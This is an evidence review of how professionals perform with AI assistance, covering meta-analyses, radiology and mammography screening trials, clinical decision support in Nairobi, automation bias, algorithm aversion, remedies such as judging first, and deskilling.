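Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. Because some scored accuracy and others error or quality, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores.

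On average, people working with AI performed better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations performed worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The second comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. If a person and an AI are equally good but answer only a few questions, one of them will usually come out ahead by luck, and the pair is then compared with that lucky score. At least one experiment in the collection used only 15 images. This bias probably explains some of the shortfall, but it can't explain why the result depended so strongly on who was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both the person and the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair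 did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Cabrera and colleagues compared different tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

Campagner and colleagues' figures for clinicians follow the same pattern. In all seven datasets, the clinicians answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision.

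| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation in capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Colorectal lesions in video clips | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

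In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the accuracy of the final decisions fell between the two. In the other three, the final decisions were more accurate than either. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only 288 decisions. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so those five show how clinicians respond to advice of a given quality but provide no evidence about any product a hospital could buy.

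Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation, based on the override condition, may also apply, since the same overriding habits can improve a weak AI's results and worsen a strong one's.

Results also varied by task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, the human-AI pair did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they wrote or drew something, the pair did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but this could be chance because it came from only 34 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the work into separate parts beforehand, so the negative average mostly reflects advice and is little evidence about deferral or pooling.

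*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, attributes the weak results partly to how the studies were designed. Most studies didn't tell participants whether their answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn where the AI went wrong. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. These are comparisons between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. Lack of feedback is still a plausible worry in professional work, since a radiologist learns the biopsy result for a patient she recalls but may hear nothing for years about one she sent home.

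Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. In the data release of 26 October 2026, the agents had kept 420 papers out of 15,495 records. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall is smaller (*g* = −0.20). The confidence interval for the full set overlaps heavily with the one from 2024, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but it has not disappeared with newer technology.

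The agents could have misread papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The auditing agent also rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. For anyone asking about today's systems, a bigger limitation is that the researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which appear long after the experiments. The agents that read the papers ran on GPT-6 Astra, which is almost certainly newer than any model in the experiments.

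In the new data, combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task came closer than other combinations to outperforming whichever of the two was better alone (*p* = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

### Advice to radiologists, physicians and judges

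In the best-known trials, professionals gained little from AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the readings, but the AI's predictions did not on average. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own impression, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

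Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested a general language model instead of an image classifier. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with their usual reference sources, or with those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

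GPT-4 diagnosed much better than the physicians did, but physicians who could use it hardly improved. The cases were written, though, so somebody had already done much of a physician's work by interviewing the patient, choosing the relevant findings and typing them up. GPT-4's lead might shrink if it had to start from a patient's complaint of feeling dizzy. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has replaced it several times since.

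The main evidence from a court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, a written promise to return, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that uses the defendant's age and criminal record to predict whether he will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial that randomly determined whether the judge saw the assessment in each case.

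Judging whether the decisions improved is harder here than in radiology, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Randomisation solves much of this problem. The groups of cases with and without the assessment should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. Researchers can count how many people in each group were released and offended, and how many were released and did not. Because the groups start out alike, researchers can also work out from these counts the difference in how many people were detained needlessly.

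Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The formula alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the assessment. In the 2024 meta-analysis, by contrast, people who were better than the AI tended to gain from working with it. The formula may have added little because the judge already had the defendant's age and criminal record in the file. The formula is also much simpler than a language model, so the trial doesn't establish what a judge would gain from a system that had read the whole file.

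### Sorting mammograms

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each woman's images, but radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could be used to choose which images need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readers or to screening with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported what radiologists found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

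In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to display only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. In the terms used earlier, this is a form of deferral in which the software determines whether one or two humans read each case and adds some advice at the end.

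The AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women (338 in total), against 5.0 per 1,000 (262 in total) in the group with two readers. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. They recalled slightly more women in that group, 1,110 against 1,027, but the difference could be due to chance, and the rate of false alarms was practically the same in both groups.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily help patients, because some would have been found at the next round while still treatable, and a few would never have caused symptoms. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, and tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per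 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88.

Lund University's press statement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 against 93. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show *non-inferiority*, and decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work. The trial met its goal because 18% is below 20%, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

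Gommers and colleagues also report higher *sensitivity* in the AI group, 80.5% against 73.8%. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group, with 82 interval cancers, and 262 of 355 in the other group, with 93 interval cancers. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11.

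Chance may explain some of the gap, since the two groups probably didn't start with exactly the same number of cancers. Most of the rest are presumably cancers that would have appeared later, or not at all. But Hernström and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. They also found no increase in the lowest grade of *in situ* cancer (cancer that has not yet spread into surrounding tissue), which is the most likely to be harmless. Screening is meant to find small invasive cancers early, but it would take a longer and larger comparison to learn whether finding more of them here saves lives.

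*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a non-randomised study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI viewer for it. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them did. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal and raised an alert when a radiologist judged an examination normal that it had classified as highly suspicious.

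After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The adjustment changed these results considerably. In the raw figures, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. Radiologists did not choose at random when to use the AI viewer, and the examinations they read with it included more that the software rated normal. Eisemann and colleagues therefore weighted the data to compare examinations with the same software rating and the same pair of readers. In a check where the AI should have made no difference, they found a difference of 0.8%, which suggests that the weighting worked. The study's results still depend on that weighting, unlike MASAI's.

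Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to a milk duct) and 0.4 was invasive. Only the first increase was statistically clear. Doctors can't reliably tell which in situ cancers will spread, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no human had read the 56.7% of examinations that the software tagged as normal. The detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than with two unaided radiologists, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. In the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 examinations tagged as normal to a consensus conference anyway. This led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole. Some screening programmes would probably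 accept that many recalls, depending on how they weigh a missed cancer against the fear caused to 94 women recalled without one being found.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's system with human readers on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services of the UK's National Health Service. Over 39 months of follow-up, the software caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, but the software correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women, 94.3% against 95.2%. In a simulation, using it in place of the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its threshold, so a service that had adopted the software without checking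 this would have used the wrong cut-off.

### A second look after the decision

The alerts in the German study are an example of the checking described in the first section. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, on fewer than 1% of the AI group's examinations. They accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women were found to have cancer. That is about 12% of all the cancers in the group, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them without help. Only later follow-up would show what happened to the women whose alerts were rejected, 1,156 in all.

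Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested the same idea with a language model at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most care there comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The newer version, AI Consult, reads the record in the background whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It shows green for no concern, yellow for an advisory that the clinician may open or ignore, and red for a problem that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she still makes the final decision.

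The developers needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. They first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. They also had to make the tool less strict about missing details in the patient's history, because it raised so many red alerts that clinicians might have begun to ignore them.

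Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, where half of the clinicians had an AI tool. Independent physicians rated the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. By these figures, clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half.

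The patients reported no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real improvement in care would be hard to detect by asking them. The drop in errors may also partly reflect better notes, because the physicians who rated the visits read the same notes that AI Consult comments on. A clinician who adds a missing detail after a yellow alert has improved the record but may not have improved the treatment. The largest drop was in history-taking errors, at 32%, which could be due to better notes or to clinicians asking more questions.

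The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, which suggests they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used. More capable models were released before the study was published, and Penda can switch to one without rebuilding AI Consult, which works with any model.

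### Why some arrangements look better than others

AI has produced gains in live practice when used for sorting and checking, but has mostly disappointed when used for advice. Some of this contrast comes from differences in what the studies compared, so it isn't enough to conclude that hospitals should use AI to sort and check.

| Study | Arrangement | Comparison | Did researchers also test the AI alone? | Outcome measured |
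|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Advice | Radiologists without AI | Yes | Accuracy |
| Written cases, GPT-4 | Advice | Physicians without GPT-4 | Yes | Score on the cases |
| Dane County | Advice | Judge without the formula | Yes, by estimate | Accuracy, using defendants' later conduct |
| MASAI | Sorting, with marks | Two radiologists | No | Cancers found, interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Sorting and checking | Two radiologists | Only in a scenario for "normal" tags | Cancers found, recalls, biopsies |
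| Penda Health | Checking | Clinicians without the tool | No | Errors in records, patients' reports |

None of the three studies with clear gains in practice compared professionals working with AI to AI alone, so they can't show complementarity. They show that professionals did better with AI than without it, which is the easier of the two tests in the meta-analyses and one that most combinations pass. The British mammogram results suggest that software alone might have done as well as some of the pairs, at least at finding cancers, and the German scenario suggests that human readings of low-risk images add little. Neither study tested screening without radiologists, and few patients would want to join such a trial.

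For a hospital deciding what to do now, the easier test may be the right one, because law or prudence often rules out using the AI alone. A lawyer asking whether a radiologist should have used the software would also want to compare how she would have done with and without it. The stricter test matters when someone proposes letting the software decide, or keeping a human in the process on the assumption that she adds accuracy.

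There are still good reasons to think the arrangement itself makes a difference. When an AI advises on every case, the person has a chance to turn any right answer into a wrong one, while a check that objects to 1% of cases leaves the other 99% alone. A person who commits to a reading before seeing the software's can't simply copy it. Sorting cases can also save work, as it did in Sweden, even where it improves nothing else. But no trial here randomly assigned professionals to either advice or checking with the same AI and the same cases. The contrast comes from comparing Nairobi with a set of written vignettes, so a better tool or an easier task might explain it.

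The evidence is weakest on what happened to the people affected. Most of the studies in both meta-analyses measured only the quality of answers. MASAI counted interval cancers, the Kenyan researchers telephoned patients, and the Wisconsin researchers recorded what defendants did after release. None found a significant improvement on those measures. The results of the first two favored AI, however, and a study can easily be too small to detect a real benefit.

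The technology in all these trials is also old. MASAI used software that was available in early 2021, the physicians had GPT-4, and Penda used GPT-4o. With newer systems, people using AI will probably do better relative to people without it, since in both meta-analyses people gained more when the AI was stronger than they were. But they may do worse relative to the AI alone, since in the 2024 analysis adding a human lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two.

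## Why do people follow AI advice that is wrong and reject advice that is right?

A professional with an AI adviser can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting right advice (under-reliance). Either error can make the pair less accurate than the AI alone, and an average score doesn't show which error caused this. A hospital needs to know, because a warning that makes its doctors more sceptical should reduce over-reliance but may well increase under-reliance.

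### Counting switches

Researchers often measure over-reliance by planting errors in the AI's advice. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, a mistake small enough to be believable.

Studies in which people answer, see the advice and then answer again give the clearest counts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, put dermatology questions to 46 physicians. After each answer, the physician saw the answer of a system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout model, with its sources, and could revise. The researchers planted nothing, because the system made enough mistakes of its own. They then calculated two rates. In the earlier notation, where the three digits stand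 for the person, the AI and the final decision, these are

$$\text{right advice taken} = \frac{P_{011}}{P_{010}+P_{011}}, \qquad \text{own right answer kept} = \frac{P_{101}}{P_{100}+P_{101}}.$$

In 171 decisions the physician was wrong and the system was right, and the physician took the system's advice in 110 of them (64%). In another 48 the physician was right and the system was wrong, and the physician rejected the advice in 31 of them (65%). Ideally both rates would be 100%.

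The same two rates follow from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published for their seven clinical datasets.

| Task | Right advice taken | Own right answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 16% | 91% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 34% | 78% |
| Inflammation in capsule endoscopy | 34% | 85% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 37% | 85% |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | 41% | 86% |
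| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 64% | 65% |
| Colorectal lesions in video clips | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 81% | 90% |

In five of the eight rows, clinicians rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. With the knee scans, they rejected right advice in 238 of 284 cases and accepted wrong advice in only 21 of 223. In the four datasets from Campagner and colleagues where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians rejected wrong advice about 85% of the time or more. These counts suggest that they did worse than the AI because they also rejected so much right advice. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI suppresses human correction.

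Other ways of measuring automation bias can mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a right judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include every case where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the figure doesn't measure how often experts gave in when the AI was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts automation bias whenever a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong one, which includes residents who would have made the same mistake unaided.

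Asking for a first answer solves that problem, but it probably also changes behaviour, since people tend to stick to what they have written down. The table may therefore understate over-reliance where the AI's answer comes first.

### What wrong advice does

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. For each image, they first saw a category suggested by a supposed AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

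| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Everyone saw a suggestion on every image, so the gap between the columns combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. Someone who always copied the system would have been right on 28 of the last 40 images, or 70%. Weighting the two columns in the same proportion gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups would have done better by copying, because they followed most of the bad suggestions and still got about a fifth of the images wrong when the suggestion was good.

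Experience protected readers more in a later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both conditions. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, too few to establish that experts are immune.

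Both studies mostly concern false alarms or wrong grades. A miss by the AI may be more dangerous, because the reader sees nothing on the screen to question. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested this using real errors made by a commercial product, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But readers correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, 39% with it compared with 21% without. The prompts carried scores, and a low score on a suspicious patch may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman.

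Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on each. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors would expect far fewer errors from ChatGPT than three in six, so the trial measures how much wrong advice harms diagnosis but not how often it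 does so in practice.

### Why people give in

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, drew on evidence from aviation, medicine and the military. It traced the bias to people shifting their limited attention away from whatever a machine already seems to cover.

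The Nottingham eye-tracking data support this only in part. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 spots a second instead of 0.47, and stayed for slightly less time. These changes are small next to a 32-point drop in detection. Readers most likely saw many of these cancers but dismissed them because there was no AI prompt.

People also defer to bad advice when they think it comes from a person. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as human or AI. So some of what researchers call automation bias is probably ordinary deference to a second opinion.

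AI errors are probably harder to catch when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become scarcer. He supposes that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have the disease they are screened for, and software that removed half the healthy cases would raise that to only 0.8% among the rest. The same should be true of looking for the AI's mistakes. A radiologist whose software errs once in 500 scans has little reason to expect an error in the next scan, while participants in an experiment with 30% wrong advice may soon become suspicious. Real-world users could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the experiments suggest, although there would be far fewer errors to catch.

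In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure unexpectedly left the frequency of wrong switches at about 7% but made the resulting estimates worse. The researchers had to discard so much data that they relied on descriptive statistics, so this is a hint at most.

Many writers also blame the fluency of language models, whose confident prose might make a wrong answer sound right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Chanda and colleagues come closest, though they studied citations rather than prose. When physicians thought at least one source supported the system's answer, they accepted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But when the advice was wrong and their own answer was right, they kept their answer only 35% of the time (8 of 23 cases) if they thought a source supported the advice,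 compared with 92% (23 of 25) if they thought none did. The researchers didn't randomise which answers had convincing sources, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Even so, the physicians were checking the evidence, as they are often told to, and this didn't reliably protect them from wrong advice when a source seemed to support it.

AI advice can change people's confidence without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave mixed reasons for changing a rating after seeing the AI's output, including that it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

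### Why people hold out

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants in their experiments chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. People seem to forgive a human forecaster's mistakes more easily, perhaps because they expect a person to learn from them.

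Aversion of this kind can't explain the whole table above. People also discount advice from other people, and a clinician who has made a diagnosis can recall her own reasons but often can't see the AI's. The radiologists in the 2023 chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight in this way. People can hold on to a first answer whatever they think of machines, so persuading doctors that AI is trustworthy may not stop them from doing so.

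### Is it a mistake to trust a system that is usually right?

Some over-reliance is reasonable. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of yes/no cases and her software on 95%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they will disagree on 230, and the software will be right in 190 of those (83%). If she can't tell which ones, her best policy is to follow the software every time. She would then be right on 950 cases, but she would give up her own correct answer in all 40 cases where only the software was wrong. An experimenter who planted errors in the software's advice would conclude that she had severe automation bias.

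Data from a realistic setting strengthen the objection. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Accuracy improved more often than it fell, so a hospital with this system would be unwise to discourage its pathologists from using it.

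Unlike the radiologist in the example, real professionals often have information beyond their own answer. Chanda's physicians nearly always resisted wrong advice when they thought the sources didn't support it, and the clinicians reading spinal X-rays took 81% of the right advice while keeping 90% of their own right answers. How reasonable it is to trust an AI also depends on how well-founded the belief in its accuracy is. The Pakistani doctors had no record of how ChatGPT performed on cases like theirs, and Dratsch's radiologists had a record of ten images that the researchers had rigged.

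### Remedies and their price

A remedy that makes people more sceptical of AI has to be judged on both errors, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Suppose that, when a professional and an AI disagree, she accepts 80% of its right advice and rejects 40% of its wrong advice before the remedy. Afterwards, she accepts 65% of the right advice and rejects 80% of the wrong advice.

| | Right decisions if the AI is right in 160 of the 200 | Right decisions if it is right in 100 |
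|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 144 | 120 |
| After the remedy | 136 | 145 |

The remedy cuts the share of wrong advice she accepts from 60% to 20%, but it makes her less accurate when the AI is good. With the weaker AI, it clearly improves her accuracy.

Chanda's figures show the same trade-off in real decisions. If the physicians had always behaved as they did when no source seemed to back the system, they would have kept about 13 more of their own right answers but missed about 52 corrections.

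*Judging first.* The most popular proposal is that professionals record their own view before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders with 70 American clinicians and a customised GPT-4. On written cases, the clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. This 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That fits the table of switches, since people who have committed to an answer change it less, and here the AI alone scored higher than the unaided clinicians.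 But the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show how well judging first protects against bad advice, which is the main reason for doing it.

The AI's second opinion in the trial was also not fully independent. The system had instructions to analyse each case on its own, but in the answer-first group it received the clinician's diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Some of that agreement comes from the AI copying the clinician, who may mistake it for confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives the clinician's diagnoses, and showing her its answer after she has given her own.

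*Cognitive forcing prompts* interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer, for example by making them wait for the advice or ask for it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so busy doctors may switch them off.

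Telling people an AI system's error rate may do little on its own to stop them from following wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. An overall error rate also doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt.

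One remedy is to show confidence case by case, which Dratsch recommends, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The best test so far is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 AI-trained doctors judged six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a confidence rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

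The published summary gives no separate results for right and wrong recommendations, so the gain could hide some under-reliance. The trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. A larger doubt is that other models may easily spot a mistake a researcher inserted, but less easily one ChatGPT made on its own, because models tend to go wrong on the same cases. The image networks that Steyvers and colleagues studied did this. If the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light turns green on an answer the doctor should question.

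*Explanations* have a poor record of helping people judge AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's output didn't remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation of a wrong answer is usually an argument for that answer. Explanations help only if they make wrong answers look worse than right ones. Campagner and colleagues suggest using explanations to indicate how reliable an individual output is, or replacing them with alternative hypotheses for the professional to consider.

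*Training* hasn't had a fair test. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial of 2025 had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the loss. A general course may also be the wrong kind of training. AuntMinnieEurope reports a proposal to train radiologists on the common ways AI fails and on cases where human and AI disagreed. Radiologists would then find out afterwards who was right, which participants in most of these experiments could not.

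## Do professionals lose skill when they work with AI?

A professional needs skill of her own to override an AI well, and working with the AI may take away the practice that maintains that skill. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, then ask an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator's control skills, especially the size and timing of his adjustments, deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced when he has to step in. He usually steps in because something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than average.

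The operator's understanding of the plant fades as well. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge thought they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that nobody could expect later generations to have those skills.

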